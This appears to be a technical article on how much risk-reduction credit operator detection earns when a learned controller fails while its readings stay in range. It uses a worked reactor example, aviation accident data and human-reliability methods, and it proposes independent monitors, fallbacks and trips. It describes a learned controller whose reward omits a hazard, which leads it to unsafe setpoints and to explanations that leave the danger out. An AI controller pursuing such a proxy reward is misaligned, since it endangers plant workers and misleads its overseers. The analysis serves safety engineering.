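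Crews recovered in six of seven similar events, the exception being the accident. On each of the two days before the accident, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, and the pilots switched off the autothrottle and landed safely. On one of these flights, the speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before they responded. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of four similar incidents on other flights, all of which ended safely.

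A failure rate of one in seven is not far from a PFD of 0.1, but with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. At least one of the recoveries took place after the accident, when Boeing had alerted the airlines, which would make the rate look too low. But pilots left many altimeter faults unreported, so there may have been more recoveries than were counted. Recorded data show that the two altimeters disagreed on 148 of the accident aircraft's last 1,143 flights.

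The Dutch Safety Board's report names the failure to monitor the airspeed among the causes. Dekker's report points out that the captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the Boeing 737 and that the airline's training met or exceeded the industry standard. If that was not enough, he argues, few other airlines can rely on their crews either. He also argues that if pilots are only told to watch the automation harder, a single sensor failure could still cause the same accident. Both views can be true, but Dekker's is more useful for a hazard review, which has to estimate how ordinary competent people will perform.

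### From the cockpit to the control room

The most obvious difference is the time available. The crew of flight 1951 had less than half a minute between the speed falling below its target and the stall warning, while the example reactor takes over an hour to become dangerous. Its operator has time to take a sample, check a trend, telephone an engineer or walk out to the vessel. Unlike an aircraft in flight, most plants can also stop.

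A slower event may also be easier to think about. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. In the same study, pilots in a simulator had more difficulty recovering from a stall when it was unexpected, and the unexpected stall increased surprise more than startle. A plant operator facing a slow event may therefore not be startled, but may still have to deal with surprise.

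Plants also have more people than a cockpit, but they spread their attention across more equipment. Flight 1951 had three pilots watching one aircraft, while one operator at the Toledo refinery watched five process units and a flare. Field operators, supervisors and engineers can help if someone calls them and describes the problem accurately. More people can also delay a decision. At Toledo, managers and engineers discussed a shutdown in the afternoon and kept the unit running.

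Much of what happened in the accident could still happen with a learned controller. A false or badly chosen value can pass every validity check, and the result can look like normal operation. The operator may know about a fault without knowing which automatic functions depend on the faulty part. If the operator corrects a setpoint while the learned controller is still on, the controller may overwrite the correction, just as the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. Any manual response should therefore begin by removing the controller's control of the setpoints.

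The slow pace also has a disadvantage, because the reactor's operators get no unmistakable warning until someone warms the vessel. Flight 1951's pilots did eventually get one, although it came too late.

### Diagnosis against the clock

The best-known estimate of how diagnosis improves with time comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. It gives the probability that a nuclear control room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time. On the standard curve, this probability is 1 at one minute, 0.1 at ten, 0.01 at twenty and 0.001 at thirty.

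The table below applies the curve to the example reactor. It assumes the operator can safely restore the old setpoints until 70 minutes after the setpoint change, when the vessel holds 100 kg of unreacted reagent, and allows five minutes for restoring them.

| First clear sign, after the setpoint change | Time left for diagnosis | Chance of no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.0001 |
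| 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 55 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 64 minutes | 1 minute | 1 |

The crew will almost certainly diagnose the fault in time if the sign appears after 45 minutes, but they have no chance if it appears after 64. A LOPA worksheet that records "response time: 70 minutes" would not show this difference. The time needed to act also comes out of the 70 minutes. Bridges and Clark mention that some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench. A response that relied on such a valve would leave the reactor's operator no time for diagnosis.

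The figures in the last column are much too optimistic for this reactor. Swain and Guttmann measured time from a compelling signal that something was wrong, usually a pattern of alarms. They assumed a crew of several licensed operators trained on a known set of emergencies. They based the curve on expert judgement because data were scarce, and estimated an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction for most of the curve. They also provided a more cautious curve for preliminary studies, with a failure probability of 0.5 after ten minutes and 0.1 after twenty.

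The operator who sees the cooling valve at 35% has some 35 minutes for diagnosis, and the standard curve gives a failure probability below 0.001 for that time. But Swain and Guttmann count diagnosis time from a compelling signal, and a valve that is somewhat less open than usual is not one. Even with alarms, people can fail far more often than the curve predicts. In the hardest scenario that Amazu and colleagues tested, which lasted 18 minutes, even the best group failed about half the time, while the curve gives about 2%. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the participants were mostly students and had to control the plant as well as diagnose the fault.

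### A wrong correction and a right one

Suppose the operator notices nothing until several hours after the setpoint change, when the unreacted reagent has levelled off at about 127 kg. Someone remarks that the reactor normally runs at 80 °C and 100 kg/h. The obvious correction is to re-enter the old setpoints.

At 80 °C the reaction uses up twice the amount present every hour, so the heat release would be

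2 × 126.6 kg × 1 MJ/kg ≈ 253 MJ/h

against a maximum cooling of 200 MJ/h. In practice, some reagent reacts while the vessel warms up, so the heat release on reaching 80 °C is nearer 240 MJ/h, which is still too much.

In an idealised calculation, the operator restores both setpoints and the temperature controller shuts the cooling valve to warm the vessel, which reaches 80 °C in about six minutes. The controller then opens the valve fully, but the temperature keeps rising, slowly at first. The 90 °C alarm sounds about 14 minutes later. In the next ten minutes the temperature climbs to nearly 120 °C and stops there only because almost all the reagent has reacted.

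For most of the first 20 minutes, the correction appears to be working. The temperature returns to normal and overshoots a little, as it might after any large setpoint change. When the alarm sounds, about ten minutes remain. Stopping the feed then would keep out only about 17 kg of reagent, and the vessel already contains about 78 kg, enough for its contents to keep heating themselves.

The right response is to take the setpoints away from the learned controller, stop the feed and hold the temperature at 72 °C. The heat release starts at about 115 MJ/h, well within the cooling capacity, and halves every 46 minutes as the reagent runs out. After about an hour, the vessel holds its normal 50 kg of reagent, and the operator can warm it to 80 °C and restart the feed.

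The two responses differ most in what happens to the feed. If the operator stopped the feed but still warmed the vessel to 80 °C, the heat release would be about 221 MJ/h when it reached that temperature. It would drop below 200 MJ/h within minutes, and in the idealised calculation the temperature would overshoot by less than a degree. That margin is too small to rely on. But stopping the feed is also a sensible response to a stuck cooling valve or a thermometer that reads low, so an operator who can't tell which fault has occurred can do that first.

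A site can make the response less dependent on diagnosis. If the instruction in the troubleshooting guide is "stop the feed, hold the present temperature, then investigate", the operator only has to recognise that the heat balance is wrong. The instruction must include holding the temperature, because an operator who thinks of 80 °C as the safe condition will want to return to it.

Alhazmi provides some evidence that a good response doesn't always need a diagnosis. In tests on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the main language model correctly identified the fault at some point in all 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown. A fixed table of rules triggered by alarm thresholds identified it in only 2 of them but kept the plant within its limits just as successfully. The example reactor, however, provides no alarm threshold to react to until it is too late.

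### Explanations and displays of intent

Designers often propose to solve the diagnosis problem by having the controller display what it is doing and why. Modern cockpits already display what the automation is doing, but Dekker reviews evidence that pilots often do not look at it. In a 2001 eye-tracking study, pilots did not look at the mode display during 62% of the automatic changes they had not expected. About ten seconds after the highlighting around the new mode had disappeared, they had still not looked at 40% of them. In a later study of 12 flights, crews never looked at about two in five of the 512 mode changes.

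On flight 1951, looking at the display would hardly have helped, because it showed "RETARD", which the pilots expected. The name of the current mode does not show the crew why that mode is active or what will happen next. Dekker criticises such displays because people have to work out the automation's future behaviour from a label, using whatever understanding they gained in training.

Explanations can give operators more information than labels, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, AI advice helped with the two easier faults but made no clear difference to the hardest. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, three-quarters of the students followed the computer aid when it named the wrong fault. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves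 and checking the computer added to their work.

An explanation can also change from one moment to the next. Alhazmi's main model identified the true cause in 85% of runs, but a run counted as correct if any of its diagnoses was right, so an operator who acted on the first diagnosis could be right less often. Alhazmi tested no human operators, and there appears to be no published trial of whether a learned controller's explanations help plant operators diagnose a fault in the controller itself.

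In the example reactor, if the operator asked why the setpoints had changed, a truthful explanation would be that 72 °C and 115 kg/h allow more feed and produce less by-product without crossing an alarm limit. This would probably reassure the operator, but it omits the unreacted reagent because the controller's reward doesn't include it.

Bainbridge thought that if people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed that people could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Few companies would accept that for a controller they bought for its efficiency. Displaying consequences instead of reasons may be more practical. In Alhazmi's tests, the plant summary projected where each quantity that had a limit was heading if nothing changed, and the model could simulate an action before taking it. A similar display for the reactor would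 show the unreacted reagent rising from 50 to 127 kg. If the operator then simulated a return to 80 °C, it would show the temperature passing 90 °C about 20 minutes later. To build this display, engineers would need a model of the reaction that includes the unreacted reagent.

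## Calculating what the credit is worth

The usual credit for operator detection is a single PFD of 0.1, which covers every step from the first sign of trouble to the final valve adjustment. A team that estimates the steps separately can see how reliable each must be and how the total changes when a learned controller fails in range.

### The chain formula

The operator prevents the accident only if every step succeeds, so

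PFD = 1 − P(signal appears) × P(noticed) × P(diagnosed) × P(acted on in time)

Each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it, so the product is exact even if the steps influence one another. P(diagnosed), for example, is the chance that an operator who has noticed the signal understands it well enough to choose the right response. But the team has to estimate each probability for the failure in question. An operator who correctly diagnoses 97% of alarmed valve faults won't necessarily do as well with a valve that is merely less open than usual.

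The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The ordinary failure is a stuck valve, for which the operator has an alarm on a separate sensor and a practised response. The last row assumes 0.1 controller failures a year and counts no other safeguards.

| | Ordinary loop failure | In-range failure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Noticed | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| Diagnosed | 0.97 | 0.6 |
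| Acted on in time | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| All four succeed | 0.904 | 0.101 |
| PFD | 0.096 | 0.90 |
| Accidents per year | 0.0096 | 0.090 |

The ordinary inputs were chosen to give the customary PFD of 0.1 and show how reliable each step must be to reach it. Four equally reliable steps would each have to succeed 97.4% of the time, and a single step that succeeds only 90% of the time would bring the PFD to 0.1 even if the other three never failed. The 0.98 for the signal is the alarm coverage for this kind of failure. If coverage were 70%, the PFD would be 0.35 with the same operator.

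If any step is close to impossible, no credit remains. King (2015), in *LOPA*, describes a real review in which the team gave a high-temperature alarm on a fuel gas heater the usual PFD of 0.1. The alarm manual included instructions to check some valves and a flow, but none to stop the heating. It also listed the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the team had judged that the scenario could kill up to 16 people. Modelling then showed that the operator had only a few minutes to act. King thought a PFD of 1.0 would be more reasonable.

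### Published values for ordinary failures

Specialists in human reliability analysis publish error probabilities for noticing, diagnosing and acting, though they disagree widely. Nespoli and Ditali, in *Human Error Probability Estimation for Process Risk Assessment*, applied two methods to a failed control loop. A feed valve opens by itself, a high-flow alarm sounds, and the operator can't close the valve from the control room. The operator then has to close another valve before the drum's critical level alarm sounds. One method was THERP, the source of the diagnosis curve that Swain and Guttmann published. The other was HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. They gave these probabilities of failure:

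| Time available | THERP | HEART |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 0.77 |

At 50 minutes the two sets of results differ by a factor of 140, so Nespoli and Ditali's view that they substantially agree is hard to accept there. The three human steps in the ordinary case have a combined failure probability of 0.078, close to HEART's 0.07. If THERP's 0.001 replaced the 0.078, the PFD would be about 0.02, nearly all of it from the missing signal.

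Evidence from process plants is closer to HEART's estimates. Bridges and colleagues put the lowest error rate for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm at one in ten "or a little better", and they apply that rate only to sites with excellent control of human factors.

*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) estimates that people are about 2.4 times as likely to make an error at 3 a.m. as at 4 p.m. If the ordinary case's 3% chance of missing the signal applies at 4 p.m., the chance at 3 a.m. is about 7%, which raises the PFD from 0.096 to about 0.14.

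### Published values for in-range failures

No published method has a category for a learned controller that fails in range, so an analyst has to choose the nearest description.

In HEART, the analyst starts from one of nine generic types of task and multiplies its basic error probability for conditions that make errors more likely. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis* gives 0.16 as the average for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension and skill, a fair description of diagnosing an in-range failure. Unfamiliarity can multiply the error rate by up to 17, and the analyst judges how much of that effect applies. With a tenth of it, the result is

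0.16 × [(17 − 1) × 0.1 + 1] ≈ 0.42

which leaves a 58% chance of a correct diagnosis, close to the 0.6 in the illustrative case. With a fifth of the effect, the chance of a correct diagnosis falls to 33%. With all of it, the formula gives an error probability of 2.7, which can only mean that the operator will fail. So HEART supports 0.6 only if the analyst has already settled on a tenth.

SPAR-H, which the NRC uses for nuclear plants, starts from an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. A missing or misleading display multiplies either by 50, so the chance of a wrong diagnosis becomes 0.5. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces this multiplier to a THERP value for operating a control that works the opposite way from what people expect. That error has a probability of 0.05, which is 50 times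 the nominal 0.001 for an action. SPAR-H uses the same multiplier for diagnosis. The 0.5 is plausible, but it is based on errors in operating controls rather than errors caused by misleading displays.

The lack of a written procedure also multiplies the error probability by 50, up from 10 in the 1995 version. An operator with a misleading display and no procedure would have a calculated error probability of 25 before any correction, so SPAR-H hardly supports a detection credit there.

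The newest of these methods has the same structure as the chain formula. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* divides a response into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The analyst multiplies their chances of success and subtracts the product from one, after including the chance that time runs out. Several of its values apply to in-range failures:

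- Detection fails 5% of the time if no alarm prompts it and people have to search for the information. It fails 10% of the time if they have only their experience to go by.
- Understanding fails 20% of the time if a key indication is missing or masked. The figure doubles if people can't see how the system fails, which leaves a 60% chance of understanding.
- If people also have no mental model of the situation, the two causes combine to 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Doubling that gives 0.88, and the chance of understanding drops to 12%.
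- Decision-making fails 14% of the time if goals conflict, as they do when stopping the feed also stops production.

The detection values are more favourable than the 0.8 in the illustrative case. But they apply to people checking their own or one another's work, and the volunteers tested by Parasuraman and colleagues reported half or fewer of the automation's failures. The illustrative 0.6 for diagnosis is at the favourable end of the range.

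The NRC estimates the chance that time runs out by comparing the spread of times crews need with the time available. It recommends a skewed (lognormal) distribution, because a few crews take much longer than the rest. Suppose the example reactor's operator has 35 minutes, the typical operator needs 15, and one in twenty needs more than 45. Then about 10% run out of time, even though the typical operator finishes with 20 minutes to spare. Together with the 14% for conflicting goals, this gives a 77% chance of acting in time, a little above the illustrative 0.7.

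The NRC acknowledges using interpolation and judgement where data were scarce. Some of the multipliers are placeholders, set at 1.1 or 1.2 because studies showed an effect without measuring its size. Bell and Williams had a similar difficulty with HEART. They reviewed about 25,000 papers and abstracts and found 180 papers with usable error data.

LOPA teams often use simpler rules. Janssens, Roosendans and Iddir (2025), in *Human Error Probability in Responding to safety Alarms*, reprint a 2007 CCPS table that allows a PFD of 0.1 if the operator has at least 10 minutes and doesn't need to troubleshoot, or at least 40 minutes with minor troubleshooting. If no written procedure covers the response, or the operator hasn't been trained in it, the PFD is 1.0 regardless of time. Most in-range failures would fall under the 1.0 rule today, and that value is not far from the illustrative 0.90.

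These methods estimate human error, so they do not give the probability that a controller fault will leave a visible sign while there is still time to act, which depends on the plant. An engineer could estimate that probability by simulating many controller faults and counting how many leave such a sign in time.

### When some failures are ordinary and some are in-range

A learned controller still relies on sensors and valves that fail in ordinary ways, so only some of its failures will be in-range. If that share is x, the average PFD is

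average PFD = (1 − x) × 0.096 + x × 0.90

| Share of in-range failures | Average PFD | Accidents per year | Accidents from in-range failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.0096 | None |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.014 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.026 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 90% |
| All | 0.90 | 0.090 | All |

If a fifth of the failures are in-range, they cause 70% of the accidents. A team that enters only the average of 0.26 in its worksheet would not see this. If the team gave in-range failures a separate row, it would also have to ask whether the other safeguards work against them.

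LOPA works in factors of ten, so a team could reasonably round 0.26 to 0.1. On a logarithmic scale, that rounding would hold until the in-range share reached about 27%. Companies that use finer steps would get a different answer. In HEPIRA, the method that Janssens and colleagues developed at TotalEnergies, a human response can have a PFD of 1, 0.33, 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. The nearest value to 0.26 is 0.33, which cuts the credit from tenfold to threefold.

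To keep the average at or below 0.1, the in-range share can be no more than

(0.1 − 0.0964) ÷ (0.8992 − 0.0964) ≈ 0.0045

or about 0.5%. A company that has never seen an in-range failure might hope to show this from its records. If the true share is x, the chance of seeing none in n failures is (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/x. Turned round, this means that after n failures with no in-range ones among them, the share could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. The company would therefore need

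3 ÷ 0.0045 ≈ 670 failures

and would have to investigate each one closely enough to recognise an in-range failure. At 0.1 failures a year, 100 learned controllers would take 67 years to produce them. A single in-range failure among them would raise the number needed to about 1,050. By the same rule, 30 drills without a failure are enough to support a PFD of 0.1 for the response they test.

The limit is this strict because ordinary failures already account for nearly all of the 0.1. If the PFD for ordinary failures were 0.05, the in-range share could be almost 6%, and about 50 failures would be enough to show that the share was that low.

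### Which input matters most

These results are open to the objection that their inputs are guesses, so the next table varies each in-range input over a wide range while holding the others constant.

| Input | Range | PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Signal appears | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.97 to 0.80 |
| Noticed | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Diagnosed | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.95 to 0.85 |
| Acted on in time | 0.4 to 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.86 |
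| All four together | Lowest to highest | 0.99 to 0.51 |

A 10% improvement in any factor has the same effect on the product, but the signal matters most because it is the smallest factor and has the most room to improve. If a signal always appeared, the PFD would fall from 0.90 to 0.66. Perfect noticing, diagnosis and action would reduce it only to 0.70, because no operator can respond to the 70% of failures that give no sign. Therefore, neither training nor a better signal can restore the credit on its own.

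Even with all four in-range inputs at their most favourable, the PFD is 0.51, about a twofold reduction in risk, so their exact values have a limited effect on the average. If a fifth of failures are in-range, the average PFD is 0.18 with the most favourable inputs and 0.28 with the least favourable. Changing the in-range share from 5% to 50% has a much larger effect, raising the average from 0.14 to 0.50. There is also less evidence for the share than for any of the other numbers.

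In the ordinary case, the PFD exceeds 0.1 if any one of the four inputs falls by 0.4 percentage points, and nobody can estimate human performance that precisely.

Existing reviews also rest on guesses. Goteti, Lindsay and Loseto (2022), in *Use Operating/Historian Data to Verify Safeguards*, call the usual failure rates and reliabilities "educated assumptions" and propose checking them against the event records that plants already store. King quotes a review that justified a loop failure rate of 0.1 a year by noting that the valve had not failed open in five years. By the 3/n rule, five years without a failure show only that the rate is below 0.6 a year. The chain formula requires a team to write down four such numbers, each of which a reviewer can question, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

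### A review that counts detection twice

Suppose a team assumes that the controller fails 0.1 times a year and that the operator misses one failure in ten. It then credits the same operator's alarm response as a separate layer with a PFD of 0.1, much as Company A's fuel tank study put operator detection into the frequency of the cause. The team records

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year

If the company tolerates one accident in 10,000 years, the remaining protection has to make up the difference:

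| Basis | Accidents per year | Highest PFD allowed for the remaining protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection counted twice | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary failures only | 0.0096 | 0.010 |
| A fifth in-range | 0.026 | 0.0039 |
| All in-range | 0.090 | 0.0011 |

The double counting hides a tenfold error even with an ordinary controller. If a fifth of the failures are in-range, the recorded frequency is too low by a factor of 26, and the plant needs a SIL 2 safety system rather than the one extra ordinary layer specified in the worksheet.

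A team can make the same mistake with two alarms. In another review that King describes, the team claimed both a low-temperature alarm (PFD 0.15) and a high-level alarm (PFD 0.1) for some of the same causes, without recording whether different people would respond. If one person answers both, King would count only one alarm, which raises the combined PFD from 0.015 to at least 0.1.

### If learned controllers fail less often

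A company might accept a weaker detection credit if the learned controller failed less often than the one it replaced. For the accident frequency to stay the same,

new failure rate = 0.1 × 0.096 ÷ new average PFD

If a fifth of failures are in-range, the rate would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.037 a year, or from one failure in 10 years to one in 27. If all failures were in-range, it would have to fall to about 0.011, or one in 93 years. The first improvement is quite possible, but showing it would take about 80 years of operation without a failure. Showing the second would take 280, although the operating time of several identical controllers could count toward the total. A LOPA also can't credit either improvement unless the company designs the controller to the IEC standard, because both rates are below the standard's limit of about 0.09 failures a year.

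The comparison also depends on what the learned controller replaces. If it writes setpoints for ordinary loops, their sensors and valves still fail as often as before, and its own failures add to theirs. The ordinary failures already produce 0.0096 accidents a year. For the total to stay within 0.01, the learned controller could have an in-range failure only about once in 2,500 years.

The case for a learned controller is stronger when it replaces manual adjustment. The ENEOS operators made an adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year. At SPAR-H's nominal error rate of 0.001 per action, they would have made about 35 mistakes a year. The next adjustment would have corrected most of them, but if one in a hundred had developed into a serious upset, there would have been 0.35 serious upsets a year. A learned controller with 0.1 failures a year, a fifth of them in-range, might then be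 the safer choice despite the weaker detection credit. To judge this, a site would need to know how often its operators' mistakes had led to upsets before it installed the controller.

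## Independent checks that can restore the credit or replace it

In the illustrative case, the operator fails to stop 90% of in-range failures, mainly because only 30% of them leave a visible sign. A check outside the learned controller can supply the missing sign. If it raised an alarm for 95% of in-range failures, and the operator then did as well as with an ordinary alarm, the PFD would be

1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.12

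If a fifth of failures are in-range, a check that detects 95% of them would lower the average PFD from 0.26 to 0.10, the customary value. Engineers can test that detection rate by simulating in-range faults chosen at random from a realistic set. Detecting 59 in a row supports the 95% figure at 95% confidence. Some checks can also act on the plant directly, replacing the operator's response.

### What each check shares with the controller

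A check is worth little if the same fault can cause both the controller and the check to fail. HSE tells designers to consider shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel as well as shared components. For a learned controller, they should also consider the simulator used to train it. If engineers build a monitor on the same simulator, any side reaction missing from the simulator will be missing from both the controller's training and the monitor.

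The table applies six options to the example reactor after the learned controller has moved it to 72 °C and 115 kg/h. The four monitors come first, starting with the least independent, followed by two automatic responses.

| Option | Inputs | Trigger | Response to this fault | Shared with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | The controller's own inputs | Readings far from the training data | None, if training covered these conditions | All sensors, training data |
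| Reference model | Temperature, cooling load | Estimate of 75 kg of unreacted reagent | Alarm after 26 minutes | Sensors, perhaps the simulator |
| Reagent balance | Feed flow, cooling load, temperature | 25 kg more reagent than normal | Alarm after 26 minutes | Sensors, unless the site adds its own |
| Reagent analyser | The vessel's contents | 7.5% unreacted reagent | Alarm after 26 minutes plus the analysis time | Nothing, if the controller doesn't use it |
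| Fallback controller | An alarm from a monitor | The same alarm | Takes over the setpoints | Valves, sensors, BPCS |
| SIS trip | Its own thermometer | Temperature below 75 °C | Stops the feed within 6 minutes | Ideally nothing |

A site can install several of these checks, but it can't necessarily credit them all. If the learned controller runs in the BPCS and causes the problem, IEC 61511 allows credit for only one protection layer there. A balance alarm and an automatic fallback that both run in the BPCS would together receive one credit.

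### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares the controller's present readings with its training data. A simple version calculates a distance from the training average that allows for readings which normally move together. For two readings that are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of *r*,

distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Feed and cooling load normally rise together in the reactor. Suppose their correlation is 0.9. If the feed is one standard deviation high and the cooling load one standard deviation low, neither reading is unusual, but the squared distance is 3.8 ÷ 0.19 = 20. It would be 2 if the readings were uncorrelated. With normally distributed data, chance alone produces a squared distance of 20 or more about once in 22,000 pairs of readings. At one independent pair a minute, an alarm set at 20 would give about 24 false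 alarms a year. A new feedstock or an unusually cold winter would add more.

This kind of detector is useful when a controller meets conditions its training didn't cover, but not when the training itself led the controller to the hazard. If the reward favoured 72 °C and 115 kg/h, the controller probably spent much of its training at those values, so the detector wouldn't flag them. It would also miss a biased sensor whose false readings resemble the training data.

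### Comparison with a reference model

A reference model predicts how a healthy plant should behave, and an alarm sounds when the readings differ too much from that prediction. If engineers feed the model the setpoints the learned controller has chosen, it predicts 72 °C and 115 kg/h, the readings match, and no alarm sounds. The comparison must therefore include something the controller cannot redefine, such as a fixed limit on unreacted reagent.

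For the reactor, the model can estimate the unreacted reagent *m* from the heat release:

m = heat release ÷ (k × 1 MJ/kg)

At 72 °C in the new steady state, this gives 115 ÷ 0.91, or about 127 kg. The estimate stays at 127 kg for as long as the fault lasts, so an operator who comes on shift hours later can still see it. But the estimate is accurate only if the model uses the right value of k. If an impurity slowed the reaction by 20%, the vessel would hold about 158 kg while the model still showed 127 kg.

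Alhazmi gave the supervising language model a list of differences between the plant's readings and a model of its normal behaviour. The software that checked the language model's actions relied on the same plant model, so an error in the plant model could cause errors in both. The language model ran when an alarm sounded and at periodic checks. In one published example, its action took effect three minutes after the alarm, but an in-range failure that raised no alarm would not be examined until the next periodic check. The tests did not include faults in the supervising controller, so they give no detection rate for those faults.

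Amblard, Groll and colleagues (2026) report the closest measurements in *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning*. They simulated an ethylene oxide plant and trained a program to recognise six hidden failures, including a flow setpoint and a temperature setpoint that were too low. The program learned short rules that an engineer can read. One rule diagnoses a leak before the compressor if the flow reading is unchanged while the gas entering the heat exchanger gets hotter.

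Amblard and colleagues reported the AUC (area under the curve) rather than a detection rate. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random run with a particular failure than to a random run without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gives 1. The last column below converts the AUC into a false alarm rate, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

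| Time after the failure | Average AUC | False alarms per check, if the program detects 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.81 | 52% |
| 6 seconds | 0.93 | 21% |
| 20 seconds | 0.98 | 5% |

Twenty seconds is fast, but a false alarm rate of 5% means more than one false alarm a day even if the program checks only once an hour. If the site tolerated 12 false alarms a year, the program would detect about 46% of failures at a single check. That is slightly worse than the operator who looks at the cooling valve once an hour and reacts below 35%. But a program can combine many checks, which should improve its performance.

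With only one flow reading and one temperature reading, the program's average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.92 for the full set of ordinary sensors. It fell to 0.88 when the program had to distinguish ten failures instead of six. The main difficulty in applying these results to a learned controller is that the simulated setpoints stayed almost constant unless a failure changed them. A wrong setpoint would be harder to pick out if the controller adjusted its setpoints all day.

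### Adding up the reagent

The reactor's heat balance reveals the fault most clearly at the start and then returns to normal. A program can preserve the evidence by adding up the differences:

accumulated reagent = sum over time of (feed − heat released ÷ 1,000 kJ/kg)

The check uses the cooling water's flow and temperature rise to calculate the heat released, then adds 2 MJ for every degree the vessel has warmed. The total starts at zero in normal operation, so it shows the reagent above the usual 50 kg.

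| Time after the vessel has cooled | Present difference | Accumulated reagent | Accumulated reagent if the feed meter reads 5% high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 kg/h | 0 kg | 0 kg |
| 30 minutes | 44 kg/h | 28 kg | 31 kg |
| 70 minutes | 24 kg/h | 50 kg | 57 kg |
| 2 hours | 11 kg/h | 64 kg | 76 kg |
| 4 hours | 2 kg/h | 75 kg | 98 kg |
| 24 hours | 0 kg/h | 77 kg | 215 kg |

An alarm at 25 kg sounds after 26 minutes, which leaves 44 minutes before the vessel holds 100 kg. Because the sum does not depend on k, it also detects a buildup caused by an impurity that slows the reaction.

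Its weakness is that it also adds up measurement errors. If the feed meter reads 5% high at a feed of 115 kg/h, the error adds about 5.8 kg/h, and the sum would cross the 25 kg limit in a little over four hours with nothing wrong in the vessel. If the meter reads 5% low, real accumulation at the same rate would go undetected. Cooling is just as hard to measure accurately. If the water warms by 10 °C, an error of half a degree in that rise changes the calculated heat by 5%.

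The program therefore has to reset the sum regularly. It should reset it to a laboratory measurement of the unreacted reagent, because resetting it to zero would erase the 77 kg along with the errors. With one sample every eight hours, a 5% meter error could still add 46 kg of error between samples.

A longer average can remove most of the measurement error. The vessel can't keep gaining reagent indefinitely, so a difference that persists for days must be a measurement error. A 5% error adds about 5 kg every hour in normal operation, while a real buildup of 77 kg, spread over a week, averages less than 0.5 kg/h. If the program subtracts the average difference over the past week and this reduces the error to 1%, the sum drifts by about 9 kg in eight hours, which makes the 25 kg alarm usable.

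### Sensors that measure something else

A second thermometer would reveal a bias in the first, but not a wrong setpoint. Toledo's new deviation alarm compares two level gauges in much the same way. To detect a wrong setpoint directly, the site would need an instrument that measures the unreacted reagent, such as an online analyser. If each analysis took ten minutes, an alarm at 7.5% would sound about 36 minutes after the change. Analysers get dirty and drift, so this one would produce some false alarms, but operators could check it against a laboratory sample.

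The alarm, like the sensor, needs some independence. For safety-related alarms, HSE repeats the advice in EEMUA 191 that the alarm system should be separate from the process control system. Each alarm should have the highest priority, stay on view while active, and have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". HSE calls an alarm safety-related when a company claims more than a tenfold risk reduction from the alarm and its operator, but the advice is sensible for any alarm meant to catch a faulty learned controller.

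### Falling back to a simple controller

An automatic fallback transfers control of the setpoints from the learned controller to a simpler one. A monitor's alarm or the loss of the learned controller's signal can trigger the transfer. The fallback responds only to failures that its trigger detects.

A fallback that returns the reactor to 80 °C and a feed rate of 100 kg/h is safe only if it happens early. After 26 minutes the vessel holds 75 kg of unreacted reagent, which would release about 150 MJ/h at 80 °C, well within the cooling capacity. After two hours the accumulated reagent would release about 228 MJ/h, and the fallback could start the runaway. A safer design stops the feed and holds the current temperature, which is also the correct manual response.

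The fallback controller can be simple, but engineers have to design it for plant upsets as well as normal operation. In Alhazmi's tests, the ordinary control loops alone often failed to prevent a shutdown. With two conventional functions added, one that corrected the product's composition and one that cut production as the plant neared a limit, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs.

A false alarm disrupts the plant less if it triggers a fallback than if it triggers a full shutdown, because a fallback keeps the plant running or stops only its feed. But if false alarms happen every week, someone will probably disable the trigger.

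### A trip that works for this fault

An SIS trip is the most independent option, and it does not depend on an operator noticing anything. But reactors usually trip on high temperature, which can be too late for an in-range failure.

Suppose someone restores the old setpoints after several hours, and the SIS stops the feed when the temperature reaches 90 °C. In the same idealised calculation as before, the reaction still runs away even though the SIS works as designed. The temperature peaks at about 110 °C, compared with nearly 120 °C without the trip.

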